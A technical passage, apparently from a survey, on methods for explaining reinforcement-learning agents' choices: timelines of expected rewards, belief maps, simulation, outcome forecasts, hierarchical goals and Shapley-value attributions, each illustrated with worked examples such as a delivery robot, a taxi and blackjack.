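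Towers also had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, summarize timelines for people who do not know reinforcement learning. In one Breakout position, the highest expected reward was 0.27, three steps ahead. Although the prompt defined these numbers as probabilities of breaking a brick, GPT-4o still described the agent as likely to break one, with "a high level of confidence". *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) describes a later test in which Towers gave people such summaries and asked them to identify an agent's goal.

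### Temporal Policy Decomposition

Retraining produces a new agent, which may not choose exactly as the old one did. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, leave the policy as it is and learn the timeline separately. Temporal Policy Decomposition (TPD) predicts *expected future outcomes*. For an outcome o, the expected future outcome h steps after the action is

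$$O_h^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,o(S_h, A_h, S_{h+1}) \mid S_0 = s, A_0 = a, \pi\,\big]$$

Here h = 0 is the step on which the agent takes a. The outcome can be the reward, one kind of reward, or an event. For an event, o is 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise, so the expected outcome is a probability. Summing $\gamma^h O_h^\pi$ over h gives a *generalized value function*, which predicts the discounted sum of any chosen quantity instead of reward.

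Event probabilities can distinguish cases that look the same in reward bars. A robot that takes the short way one time in ten has an expected hazard reward of −0.4 on the step after "forward", and so does a robot that always crosses a puddle with a penalty of 0.4. But the probability of a penalty on that step is 0.1 for the first robot and 1 for the second. If exactly one of a list of events happens on each step, and a given event always brings the same reward, the program can also calculate the expected rewards by multiplying each event's probability by its reward.

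To learn the timeline, TPD uses a technique from De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*. It keeps a separate value function for each horizon: one for the next step only, one for the next two steps, and so on up to H. The update for horizon h is

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow Q_h(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q_{h-1}(s',a') - Q_h(s,a)\,\big]$$

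where $Q_0$ is always 0 and a′ is the action the policy would take in s′. For a timeline of events, the event's 0 or 1 replaces r. Subtracting neighbouring horizons isolates one step. The robot's values for "forward" over one, two and three steps are 0, 0 and 8.1, so the third step contributes 8.1. Dividing by γ² gives the undiscounted reward of 10.

De Asis and colleagues used fixed horizons to make learning stable, not to explain agents. In ordinary temporal-difference learning, an estimate helps to set its own target, which can make neural networks diverge. With fixed horizons, each estimate depends only on estimates for shorter horizons. Computation and storage grow in proportion to the horizon H, although the updates can run in parallel.

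They also describe a version of Q-learning in which each horizon has its own greedy policy, which would give a false timeline. With two steps to go from the start, the best plan after "forward" is the short way, worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. With three steps, it is the long way, worth 8.1. Subtracting each horizon's value from the next one's gives [0, 5.4, 2.7], which matches no route through the building. TPD avoids this because it uses the same policy for every horizon.

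Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the fixed-horizon values converge with probability 1 if they are stored in a table and the data include every state–action pair infinitely often. The learning rates must be positive, never increase, and shrink at the rate that drQ's theorem requires. They prove this one horizon at a time, starting with the shortest. The one-step value is an average of observed rewards, so it converges. The two-step value then has a stable target and converges too, and the same argument applies to each longer horizon up to H. The earlier proof by De Asis and colleagues required a condition on the errors at neighbouring horizons that is hard to check in practice. The new theorem does not require that condition, but it does not cover neural networks.

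### A taxi with limited fuel

Ruggeri and colleagues tested TPD on a taxi that crosses a small grid, picks up a passenger and drops them off. The taxi earns 10 for the pickup and 20 for the drop-off. It loses 1 for each move and 100 if it runs out of fuel. One move in ten fails because of traffic but still uses a unit of fuel.

Two of their explanations come from states that differ only in the fuel level. With 10 units, the taxi would most likely pick up the passenger after 4 or 5 steps and drop them off after 9 or 10, without refuelling. With 9 units, it would most likely refuel between steps 4 and 12, and would not pick up the passenger until about step 18 or later. The timelines show this threshold in the policy. They also show that the taxi with 10 units could fail at step 10 if it met traffic three times. A designer who finds that risk too high could increase the penalty for running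 out of fuel.

In another state, the policy chose south and the contrast action was east. After south, the pickup was most likely at step 2 and the drop-off at step 7, but the taxi had about a 0.5 probability of running out of fuel at step 6. After east, it would refuel first. The total risk of running out was similar on both routes, so east had the lower value because of the longer trip and the refuelling. Someone who saw only that south had the higher value would not know that it failed about half the time.

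Because the environment is small, the researchers could compute the true probabilities. The mean squared error was at most 0.0006 for any type of event, and they concluded that the explanations were reliable. But a small average error doesn't show that individual explanations are reliable. Most events have a probability near zero at most steps, so the average will be small even if the few important numbers are wrong. Depending on the type of event, the largest error was between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the policy chose, and between 0.21 and 0.78 for the others. For running out of fuel after an action the policy rejected, the largest error was 0.34.

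The estimated event probabilities also tend to be too low, because all the estimates start at zero and those for longer horizons can't become accurate until those for shorter horizons do. The program calculates the probability that the episode has ended by subtracting all the others from 1, which makes it too high. The charts therefore label it "terminated/unknown".

Learning to explain took 5 million steps, ten times as many as learning the policy, and used a fixed learning rate of 0.1, which violates a condition of the convergence theorem. The explanations also used a discount factor of 1, while the policy had learned with 0.99. A factor of 1 makes the probabilities easy to read, but the chart then omits the discounting used to choose actions. With a factor of 0.99, a drop-off reward of 20 is worth 18.1 after 10 steps and 14.9 after 29. The omission would be worse for the delivery robot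 at γ = 0.7, where undiscounted timelines of [0, 0, 10] and [5, 0, 0] would make turning back look like a mistake. A chart of undiscounted rewards should include the policy's discount factor and, if possible, the discounted timeline.

### How much can lie beyond the horizon

A timeline has to stop somewhere. If every reward is between −1 and 1, the part of the action value that comes after the first H steps is at most

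$$\gamma^H + \gamma^{H+1} + \gamma^{H+2} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

in size. For rewards up to $R_{\max}$ in size, the bound is $R_{\max}$ times as large. Some examples for rewards between −1 and 1:

| Discount factor | Steps shown | Largest possible missing value | Share of the largest possible action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 0.42 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 30 | 74.0 | 74% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 36.6 | 37% |
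| 0.99 | 459 | 0.99 | 1% |

At γ = 0.99, a chart of the next 100 steps can leave out more than a third of the largest possible value. When a chart compares two actions, it leaves out part of each action's value, so the error in the difference can be twice the bound for one action.

The bound is often far too large because it assumes the largest possible reward on every later step. For the delivery robot, with rewards up to 10 and H = 3, it gives 72.9, although every episode is over by then and no reward is missing. If the program also has the full action value for the same policy and discount factor, subtracting the timeline's discounted rewards from it gives an estimate of the missing amount. TRD provides this estimate as its last entry, which shows how much reward the agent expects later but not when. In a game with a single reward at the end, that entry may contain almost all of the expected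 reward. Towers names such sparse rewards as the method's main weakness and expects that adding more steps would also add noise.

### Which method needs what

A third way to get a timeline is to simulate the future. *TalkToAgent* uses simulation because it needs no retraining, and splits the action value by both kind of reward and time step. Following van der Waa and colleagues, it simulates the most probable future. One run is enough if nothing happens by chance. But if a robot takes the short way one time in ten, the most probable run shows a dry delivery and no hazard, while the average of many runs shows an expected hazard of −0.4 on the second step.

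| | TRD | TPD | Averaged simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent explained | a retrained agent that acts on the timeline's total | the existing policy | the existing policy |
| Access needed | the agent's network and its training environment | the policy, and experience that includes the contrast actions | a simulator that can restart from the exact state |
| Main cost | retraining, and N + 1 outputs per action | H value functions for each outcome | many runs for each explanation |
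| Output | discounted reward per step, plus a remainder | expected reward or event probability per step, up to H | any recorded quantity per step |
| Largest published test here | Atari games | a small taxi grid | a system of four water tanks, with one run per explanation |

TPD suits a finished controller if someone can safely try actions the controller would not choose. For an agent with an actor and a critic, TRD can turn the critic's output into a timeline of expected rewards, but the actor still chooses actions without using it. If a good simulator exists, averaging simulated runs is the simplest method, and the results can be used to check either of the other two.

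### A sure reward or a gamble

An expected reward of 0.5 on some step can mean a certain reward of 0.5 or an even chance of a reward of 1. The Atari timelines avoid this ambiguity because the networks learn from clipped rewards, which are 0 or 1 in the games shown, so the expected reward equals the probability of getting a reward. But clipping also hides differences in the size of rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a dot and eating a ghost both count as 1, although the game awards very different points for them.

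An agent that maximizes expected return values a sure reward and a gamble with the same average equally. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the example of a certain payoff of 100 and a coin flip for 0 or 200. A person deciding whether to let the agent proceed may care a great deal about the difference. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the probabilities of different total returns, but not of the rewards at each step. Towers proposes learning a distribution for every step of the timeline, and also splitting each step by kind of reward.

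Even a reward distribution for every step would not show how rewards at different steps are related. Suppose a timeline shows a 50% chance of a reward of 1 on step 23 and a 50% chance on step 24. The agent may be certain to shoot one alien, on one step or the other, or it may have an even chance of shooting two aliens or none. The timeline is the same in both cases. To distinguish them, a display must also show the spread of the total reward or some complete simulated runs.

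Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, built an agent that predicts the variance of its return as well as the average. The variance is 0 for the certain payoff of 100 and 10,000 for the coin flip. They tested the agent on tic-tac-toe and a four-by-four version of Minesweeper, mainly to find which parts of the board made the return more or less certain. They note that their results do not show whether the predicted variances are the right size. The variance also excludes uncertainty from too little training, so a low variance does not mean the forecast is reliable.

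Like a single value, a timeline assumes a particular later policy, but it can reveal more about that policy. If a technician makes the robot always take the short way, and the robot relearns its values, the timeline for "forward" changes from [0, 0, 8.1] to [0, 5.4, 0], and the earlier reward reveals the new route. But a timeline cannot distinguish between routes that give the same rewards at the same times. In Yau and colleagues' two-move example, going up twice and going down twice both give [0, 2]. To show which way the agent expects to go, an explanation has to include the states themselves, which their belief maps record.

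## Showing which states and goals the agent expects to reach

For each action the agent could take now, a belief map gives the discounted number of times it expects to be in each state and take each action there. The delivery robot's maps for "forward" are small enough to print in full (γ = 0.9):

| What the robot does at the junction | Start, forward | Junction, long | Junction, short | Corridor, deliver | Map × rewards |
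|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| takes the long way | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| takes the short way | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 5.4 |
| takes the long way nine times in ten | 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.729 | 7.83 |

The last column is the sum of each row's entries after each is multiplied by the reward for that step, which gives the action values worked out earlier. The supervisor can see from the "junction, short" column whether the robot expects to cross the wet floor. The column also shows where the hazard is, since the third robot's hazard value of −0.36 comes entirely from the junction (0.09 × −4).

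### Learning the map alongside the values

Yau and colleagues update the map whenever the agent updates an action value. After the agent takes a in s and arrives in s′, the program computes

$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 for the state and action just visited and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest action value in s′. The rule is the Q-learning update with this table in place of the reward.

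The proof that the map always matches the values is short. Let R be the table of rewards, and let H·R mean "multiply entry by entry and add up". Suppose H·R equals the action value for every state and action before an update. Since $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}\cdot R$ is just the reward r, the update gives

$$\mathbf{H}_{\text{new}}(s,a)\cdot R = (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a^*)\,\big] = Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)$$

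If the map and the action values all start at zero, they match at first and therefore after every update. The map has to use the same steps, learning rate and next actions as the values, so the program learns the map during training. The state and action must also determine the reward. In blackjack the dealer's hidden cards make the reward random, so Yau and colleagues added four end states: bust, won, drew and lost.

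The zero start matters most for actions the agent has rarely tried. Programmers sometimes start all action values high to encourage exploration. Suppose they start at 10 and the map starts at zero. The gap D = Q − H·R then changes by the rule

$$D(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,D(s,a) + \eta\gamma\,D(s',a^*)$$

The gap shrinks with experience, but it stays at 10 for an action the agent never takes, which may be the contrast action someone asks about.

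For deep Q-networks, a second network predicts the map. Its random initial weights break the first step of the proof. The proof would still fail if the outputs started at zero, because each training step also changes the outputs for other states, and changes them differently in the two networks. An engineer can still compute H·R for the displayed state and compare it with the action value. The map's training target needs to be evaluated at the next state, as in the rule above, but the printed loss for the network version uses the current state, apparently by mistake.

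The main practical limit is the size of the maps. Yau and colleagues' taxi task has 500 states and six actions, which makes 3,000 state-action pairs. A full set would need one map per pair, each with 3,000 numbers, or 9 million numbers in total. They suggest predicting visits to a few human concepts instead, such as "a pinned piece" in chess.

### Maps that match the values but not the world

In simplified blackjack, a well-trained agent had a total of 10 against a dealer showing 7. Its map for drawing a card showed that it expected to keep drawing until its total was high. The map peaked at 20 because so many cards count as ten.

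Yau and colleagues also trained an agent on a small, fixed set of past blackjack games. With a total of 7 against a dealer's 5, it expected to go bust more often than the well-trained agent did. No single card can take a total of 7 over 21, so the expected busts came from later draws. Because it expected to bust more often, the agent stopped drawing too early.

The poor agent's map could match its action values exactly because both came from the same unrepresentative games. The map was a wrong forecast of the game, but it helped explain why the agent stopped early. A simulation with real cards would not have revealed the agent's mistaken expectation.

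The map and the simulation mismatched in a different way in cart-pole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. The simulator is deterministic, so repeated runs from one starting point follow the same path. The map was much more spread out because the agent sees positions and speeds only as 162 coarse states and cannot distinguish the many real situations within each one. The map therefore describes an average over those situations, while the simulation describes only one of them.

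Two cart-pole agents also gave opposite explanations for the same state. The maps for an agent that had learned by averaging returns favoured pushing right because pushing left risked reaching the edge, while the maps for a Q-learning agent favoured pushing left. Yau and colleagues warn that a map applies to one trained agent and may not hold even for a similarly trained one.

In the taxi task, the agent fetches a passenger and drives to a destination. Early in a trip, the map showed several possible outward and return routes overlaid. As the trip went on, these narrowed to the single shortest path. Subtracting the second-best action's map from the best action's revealed two different but equally good routes, which action values cannot distinguish. Another comparison showed that the second-best action would leave the taxi stuck in place. The neural-network agent's maps were similar but fuzzier.

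A map doesn't show the order or timing of visits. At γ = 0.9, an entry of 0.81 could mean a certain visit two steps from now or a 90% chance of a visit on the next step. Entries can also exceed 1. A robot that waited in one place forever would have an entry of 10 for that place. Chung and colleagues find these discounted counts harder to interpret than the probability that an event happens within a set number of steps. Setting γ = 1 makes the entries undiscounted expected counts, but then they no longer add up to the values of an agent that discounts future rewards.

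The idea goes back to the *successor representation*, which Dayan introduced in 1993 and which holds the expected discounted visits to each state. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) still uses it, for learning under constraints. To handle large problems, a network learns a short list of features and predicts their discounted sums instead of visits to individual states. But the learned features have no names, so a person can't read them as she would read a map of the taxi's grid.

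### Running the policy forward

Unlike a map, a simulation shows the order of events. Van der Waa and colleagues build a policy from the user's question, simulate it alongside the agent's own policy and describe the results in words. Classifiers label each simulated state with concepts such as "next to a wall" or "in the forest". The designer marks outcomes as good or bad in advance, and a template produces sentences about what the agent will mostly do, what it will encounter and what that will cause.

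By default, the program reports only the most likely path, which may still be improbable. If the most likely next state has a 90% chance at each of 20 steps, the whole path has a 12% chance.

If no simulator exists, a network can learn one. In the Sokoban tests by Chung and colleagues, simulation became unreliable only when the learned model was poor. With an accurate model, simulation predicted actions even better than the internal plans of agents that search ahead. One of the poor models was too small and let a box pass through a wall. In a poor model, an agent meets states it never saw in training and may not behave as it normally does.

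The learned model must also produce the same kind of input that the agent receives. For a car that drives from camera images, the model would have to generate realistic video.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) adds a reverse model to an agent that already uses a forward model in training. The reverse model learns from the same experience in reverse order and predicts the state that came before a given action and result. If a user asks why the robot did not pick up the milk, the forward model predicts where that action would have led. The reverse model then produces an image of an earlier state that fits the action and its predicted result. The user can compare this image with the real scene and perhaps move something.

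In their study, 70 people watched a robot fail to make coffee in a game world and had to identify what had changed. Those who saw the generated images were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for those who saw only the video and snapshots. The set-up favoured the method because the researchers deliberately trained each agent on one unchanging layout. The generated images probably resembled it, which would have reduced the task to spotting the difference.

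The reverse model also finds a state that could have come before the action, but the policy would not necessarily choose that action there. An engineer can check whether it would by giving the generated state to the policy.

### Splitting a value by what happens next

Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Based on Q-Value Decomposition by Expected State Transitions*, keep the existing agent and ask how good an action would be under each kind of event that might follow it. The user defines the kinds, and each gets an extra critic that learns only from steps on which that event occurred. If kind k has probability $p_k(s,a)$ after the action, and the kinds cover every possibility without overlapping, then

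$$Q(s,a) = \sum_k p_k(s,a)\,Q_k(s,a)$$

The training target for each critic is the reward plus the discounted value that the original agent gives to the next state. If a critic for floods used its own estimate instead, its values would reflect a flood at every later step, because it learns only from floods. With the agent's value in the target, they reflect a flood at the next step and ordinary chances afterwards.

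They tested this on a small planning problem in which an agent places power-supply vehicles in three areas before an accident. Each vehicle covers 10 megawatts of lost power. Counting every possible amount of damage gave 125,240 combinations, but four critics were enough, one for an accident in each area and one for an accident in all three. The agent put 15 vehicles in each area, and the critics' average was within 3.5% of the agent's own value.

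The fifteen vehicles in the first area could cover 150 megawatts, but an accident there could cause a loss of up to 200, so the critic for that area gave a low value. A user might propose moving five vehicles there from the third area. The critics showed that this would fully cover the first area but leave the third exposed, and the agent rated the move as a net loss.

They also showed that the agent's preferences were still changing after its score had levelled off. The score seemed to settle after about 500 episodes, but the agent did not yet prefer the even split. Its estimates for the rarer accidents varied between training runs, and it ranked the even split best only by 1,500 episodes.

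Training took about five times as long with the four critics as without them. More fundamentally, the method splits only the next step. For the delivery robot, "forward" always leads to the junction, so there would be one critic with a value of 8.1, and the wet floor would stay hidden. The critics also reproduce any errors in the agent's value of the next state, so close agreement with the agent does not show that either is right.

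### Building the value from forecasts

Neither a belief map nor an extra critic affects what the agent does. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, instead build an agent that can't choose without its forecasts. The designer names some outcomes, such as fuel use or a safe landing. One network predicts the discounted sum of each outcome under the agent's own greedy policy, so each forecast is a generalized value function. A second network, the combining function C, turns the forecasts into an action value:

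$$Q(s,a) = C\big(F_1(s,a), \dots, F_n(s,a)\big)$$

For the delivery robot, the outcomes could be a delivery, a wet-floor crossing and a return to base. The forecasts for "forward" are 0.81, 0 and 0. C could be 10 × delivery − 4 × crossing + 5 × base, which gives 8.1. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the outcomes are the reward types and C adds them up.

The two networks train separately on the same steps. The combining function learns to match the usual Q-learning target and treats the forecasts as fixed inputs. The forecasting network learns only to predict the outcomes, so training cannot turn its forecasts into hidden codes that help the agent earn reward but no longer predict those outcomes.

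The forecasts describe a policy that depends on those same forecasts. Lin and colleagues prove that a table version still reaches the optimal policy, with forecasts as close to correct as desired, if the targets stay frozen for long enough between updates. The chosen outcomes must also be informative enough that two actions have the same updated value whenever the combining function cannot distinguish their updated forecasts. Whether the result holds when the targets change at every step is an open question.

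When C is not a simple sum, the program has to calculate how much each forecast contributes to the difference in value between the two actions. It moves in a straight line from the contrast action's forecasts to the chosen action's, averages how steeply C rises with each forecast along the way, and multiplies that average by the difference in the forecast. Suppose C multiplies two forecasts, which are 3 and 2 for the chosen action and 1 and 1 for the contrast action. The actions' values are then 6 and 1. Because C is a product, its slope with respect to each forecast equals the other forecast. The second forecast averages 1.5 along the line, so the difference of 2 in the first forecast contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3. The first forecast averages 2, so the difference of 1 in the second contributes 2 × 1 = 2. These contributions add up to 5, the difference between the two values.

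Lin and colleagues call an explanation *sound* if its parts add up to the gap in action values in this way. They object that explanations by simulation are not sound, since nothing ties the simulated events to the agent's comparison of its actions. But a sound explanation can still rest on a false forecast, because soundness concerns only the agent's arithmetic.

In cart-pole and Lunar Lander, these agents eventually performed as well as ordinary deep Q-networks. In Tug of War, a strategy game built on StarCraft II, an agent with 17 forecasts won nearly every game against the opponent it had trained with. A network of the same shape that did not learn the forecasts failed to learn the game. By the end of training, the forecasts had a small average error when compared with simulated outcomes for every action in a set of test states.

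Two of the examples exposed flaws in the agents. In cart-pole, when the cart was near the right edge, the agent pushed left, mainly because of the cart's position. In the mirrored state, the agent should have pushed right, but it pushed left again, towards the nearby edge, and the explanation gave the pole's angle as the reason. The agent had apparently not learned how much the left edge mattered.

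In Tug of War, an agent facing a large attack in the bottom lane had enough money to defend itself, but it bought a single building and lost. The explanation showed that the damage it expected to do in the top lane dominated its decision. The agent had never lost to such an attack in training. A person could find this mistake only because the designer had made damage in each lane a separate outcome. With a single outcome equal to the reward, the agent would in principle learn just as well, but its explanation would be no better than a plain action value.

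### Goals that the agent acts on

People can also predict a robot's behaviour from its goal if that goal is explicit. In Saulières's survey, 20 works use hierarchical policies, in which a higher level sets subtasks for a lower one, and 12 of the 20 aim to make the policy interpretable. One of these, by Rietz and colleagues, combines a hierarchical policy with reward decomposition. It uses the goal as context for the reward-decomposition bars rather than as the whole explanation.

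The navigation robot has two levels. The higher level observes the arena and picks one of 121 grid points as the hierarchical goal, which stays fixed while the lower level works towards it. The lower level receives the goal's coordinates as part of its state and chooses the individual steps. It learns with drQ, and its navigation reward is for reaching the goal rather than the two targets. It trained with random goals before the higher level started to learn.

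Knowing the goal changes how an observer reads the obstacle bar. When the goal lay beyond the obstacle, the robot preferred south, and the reward difference explanation showed that it was avoiding the obstacle's penalty rather than making progress. When the goal lay elsewhere, the robot preferred east. South was still slightly better for avoiding the obstacle's penalty, but not by enough to make up for the lost progress.

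Each goal shows at most the next 2.5 metres, because the lower level has only ten steps to reach it. To learn why the robot chose that goal, an observer needs an explanation of the higher level's choice. The framework also allows decomposed values at the higher level, but in the experiment that level had an undivided reward.

A goal also does not show whether an obstacle bar is small because the detour is safe or because the robot has not learned about a penalty. Rietz and colleagues say their method is not meant to fix such problems. They also designed the hierarchy by hand, and the choice of grid points limits how informative a goal can be. They left a user study to future work, so their evidence that goals help is their own reading of the charts.

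Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, define actions that each specify a goal. Their robot arm chooses a point in an image, rather than a direction to move, and a built-in movement then grasps whatever is there. For each property of interest, such as colour or shape, a network produces a *Q-Map*, an image-sized grid with a component value for every point. The robot adds up the grids and picks the point with the highest total. As in drQ, training updates every component using the action that is best overall.

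If the delivery robot worked this way, its choices at the start would be "deliver by the long way", "deliver by the short way" and "return to base". With the same rewards and delays, the task and hazard values would be 8.1 and 0 for the long way, 9 and −3.6 for the short way, and 5 and 0 for returning to base. The names would make the route clear, but the robot could no longer change its choice at the junction.

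The arm picked a best-scoring object on 90.9% of its attempts, compared with 87.6% for ordinary Q-learning, a small difference given how much the runs varied. A simulated aircraft choosing landing places reached 90% with both methods.

One published explanation shows that the bars can be hard to interpret even when the goals are clear. The arm preferred a blue cube to a red one. The blue cube's value was 0.54 higher for colour and 0.229 lower for shape, and ChatGPT, which turned the numbers into sentences for the user, wrote that the red cube had the higher shape value. Both objects were cubes, and picking up any cube earns the same shape reward, so the difference in shape value must come from something else, such as the chance of a failed grasp, rewards from later picks or an error in the network.

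Because the actions are abstract, the Q-Maps also don't show how the arm will move, so a supervisor can't use them to check whether it will knock something over on its way to the cube. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that if two objects have identical properties, the explanation cannot show why the robot took one and not the other.

Some agents form intermediate plans without any built-in goals. Bush and colleagues read such plans from the activity of a Sokoban agent. They found that the agent seemed to search from both ends of the problem at once and that it improved when given extra time to compute. A plan read early in this process may therefore differ from the one the agent follows.

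### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | the policy and a good simulator or learned model | events in order | unlikely outcomes, if it reports one run |
| Belief map | learning alongside the values, and few states | expected visits to each state | order and timing |
| A critic for each kind of next event | the agent's critic and stored experience | the action's value if that event comes next | choices after the next step |
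| Outcome-forecast agent | named outcomes and an agent built around them | the forecasts behind the choice | outcomes nobody named |
| Hierarchical goal | an agent with two levels | the next intermediate target | the route, and what follows the target |
| Q-Map | built-in movements and separable rewards | the object or place the action is aimed at | the movement itself |

If a supervisor wants to know what the agent will do and a faithful simulator exists, simulation is the best choice. It works with a finished agent, shows events in order and can record anything the simulator contains, including things the agent has no reason to track. In Chung and colleagues' tests, the hidden activity of agents without an explicit planner did not help predict whether they would step on a marked square, probably because the square had no effect on the reward.

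A belief map is useful to an engineer who wants to know what the agent learned to expect and can add the map before training starts. She should compare it with the states the agent visits in simulation. If the map shows more crashes than the simulation does, the agent may have learned from unrepresentative experience, and more varied training might change its behaviour. For problems too large for a map, forecasts of a few named outcomes can also show what the agent expects, and an agent built around these forecasts uses them to choose its actions.

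A stated goal is worth showing only if the agent acts on it. An engineer can easily test this by changing the robot's goal while keeping the robot in the same place, and seeing whether its actions change. The engineer should also record how often the robot reaches the goals it is given, because a goal it regularly misses doesn't reliably predict where it will go.

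## Attributing a value to features of the situation

Forecasts and goals explain an action value by what the agent expects to happen next. Other methods try to identify which features of the present state, such as the battery level or the position of an obstacle, produced the value. Many of them divide the value among the features using the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory.

The Shapley value, proposed by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, is a rule for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. If the players join one at a time, each player's share is the change in the payoff when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a bill and none can pass one alone, so each party has a Shapley value of one third.

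In an explanation the players are features, and v(C) is the output when only the features in the set C are known. If F is the full set, the contribution of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. The contributions add up to the difference between the output with every feature known and the output with none. Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets a short list of fairness conditions, one of which is that two features with the same effect in every combination get equal credit. But the conditions hold for any output an engineer decides to divide, so meeting them doesn't show that she picked the right output.

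### A large contribution that decides nothing

Suppose a robot must choose between a left and a right corridor. A charged battery adds 20 to the value of both actions, because the robot can make more deliveries afterwards. An obstacle takes 1 from "left" only. With a low battery and no obstacle, "left" is worth 5.5 and "right" is worth 5. Measured from that starting point, the contributions in a state with a charged battery and an obstacle are:

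| | Starting value | Battery | Obstacle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5.5 | +20 | −1 | 24.5 |
| Right | 5 | +20 | 0 | 25 |
| Right minus left | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |

The robot goes right. The battery contributes most in the attributions for both actions, but the robot would also have gone right with a low battery. Without the obstacle, it would have gone left. The obstacle alone explains the choice, yet its contribution in the attribution for going right is 0.

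The bottom row gives the right answer, and existing methods can compute it. Shapley values are linear, so an engineer can subtract the feature contributions for one action from those for another, provided she hid the features in the same way for both. Reward difference explanations use the same subtraction, with reward types instead of features.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, found the same problem in chess. In one position, the program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps the opponent's rook and queen. Stockfish's own queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the value of every move by roughly the same amount, so earlier methods highlighted it. Their method converts the action values into shares with a softmax, which depends only on the differences between those values, and measures how far the chosen move's share falls when a piece is removed.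 In the corridor example, "right" has a share of 0.62. Draining the battery leaves it at 0.62, and removing the obstacle lowers it to 0.38. Chess players solved more puzzles with the resulting maps than with the older ones.

The method also lowers a feature's score if the feature changes how the other actions compare with one another. This rule is doubtful for a contrastive question. If the robot had a third corridor to choose from, the rule would lower the obstacle's score, though the obstacle would still be the reason the robot avoided the left corridor.

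Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, divide the difference between two action values directly among the features of the situation and call the results counterfactual Shapley values. One of their tests is a small grid in which moving right is always best. In the top left square, moving right is worth 11, with 3.2 attributed to the row and 7.8 to the column. Moving up is worth 9, with 3.2 attributed to the row and 5.8 to the column. The whole difference of 2 is therefore attributed to the column, the coordinate that moving right changes. Moving down is also worth about 9, but the difference between moving right and moving down is split into −1.1 for the row and 3.1 for the column.

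These numbers explain how strongly the agent prefers an action, which is not quite the same as explaining its choice. An agent in this grid would move right whatever it knew about its position, so neither coordinate affects what it does. A feature that increases the preferred action's lead in value from 1 to 10 gets a large contribution even if the agent would have chosen the same action without it.

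### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argued that attributions of a policy and of a value function both leave out how features affect the agent's performance. Their 2025 paper develops this into a framework called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). It has three targets, each with its own v(C):

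| Target | Quantity divided among the features | What hiding a feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | $\mathbb{E}[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C]$, the probability of the action given the known features | the choice in this state |
| Outcome | the expected return if the agent chooses in this state from the known features alone and acts normally everywhere else | the choice and what results from it |
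| Prediction | $\mathbb{E}[\hat V(S) \mid S_C = s_C]$, the estimated return given the known features | the estimate only |

The car that follows road signs, mentioned earlier, shows how much the three can differ. Each sign gives a direction and a distance. The sign at the first junction, where both turns are equally good, is "right, 10 miles". The sign at the second, where a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the episode, is "left, 2 miles". Every move gives a reward of −1, and arriving gives a reward of 10. If neither feature is known, the car could be at either junction, but either feature alone is enough to tell which.

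| Junction | Quantity | Neither feature known | One or both known | Contribution of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| First | return obtained | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First | return predicted | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Second | probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Second | return obtained | 4 | 9 | +2.5 |
| Second | return predicted | 8.5 | 9 | +0.25 |

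At the first junction, the sign lowered the estimate because it showed that the car was still far away. But the sign also caused the turn, so someone who read the prediction row as the reason for the turn would wrongly conclude that the sign had counted against it.

The contribution in the prediction row measures what an observer learns from a feature about how well the car will do, rather than why the car acts as it does. Every value in the row's average belongs to the original policy, which always sees every feature, so hiding a feature from the estimate never changes what the car does.

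Value attributions can give weight to features that don't affect the agent's choice and miss features that do. In a grid where north is always the best move, Beechey and colleagues found that the vertical coordinate contributed −0.5 to the value of going north, because squares in that row are further from the goal. In tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, a good agent always draws, so every state has a value of 0 and no square contributes to the prediction. Even when two of the opponent's marks force the agent to block, the value attribution gives them no weight, whereas the outcome attribution identifies them.

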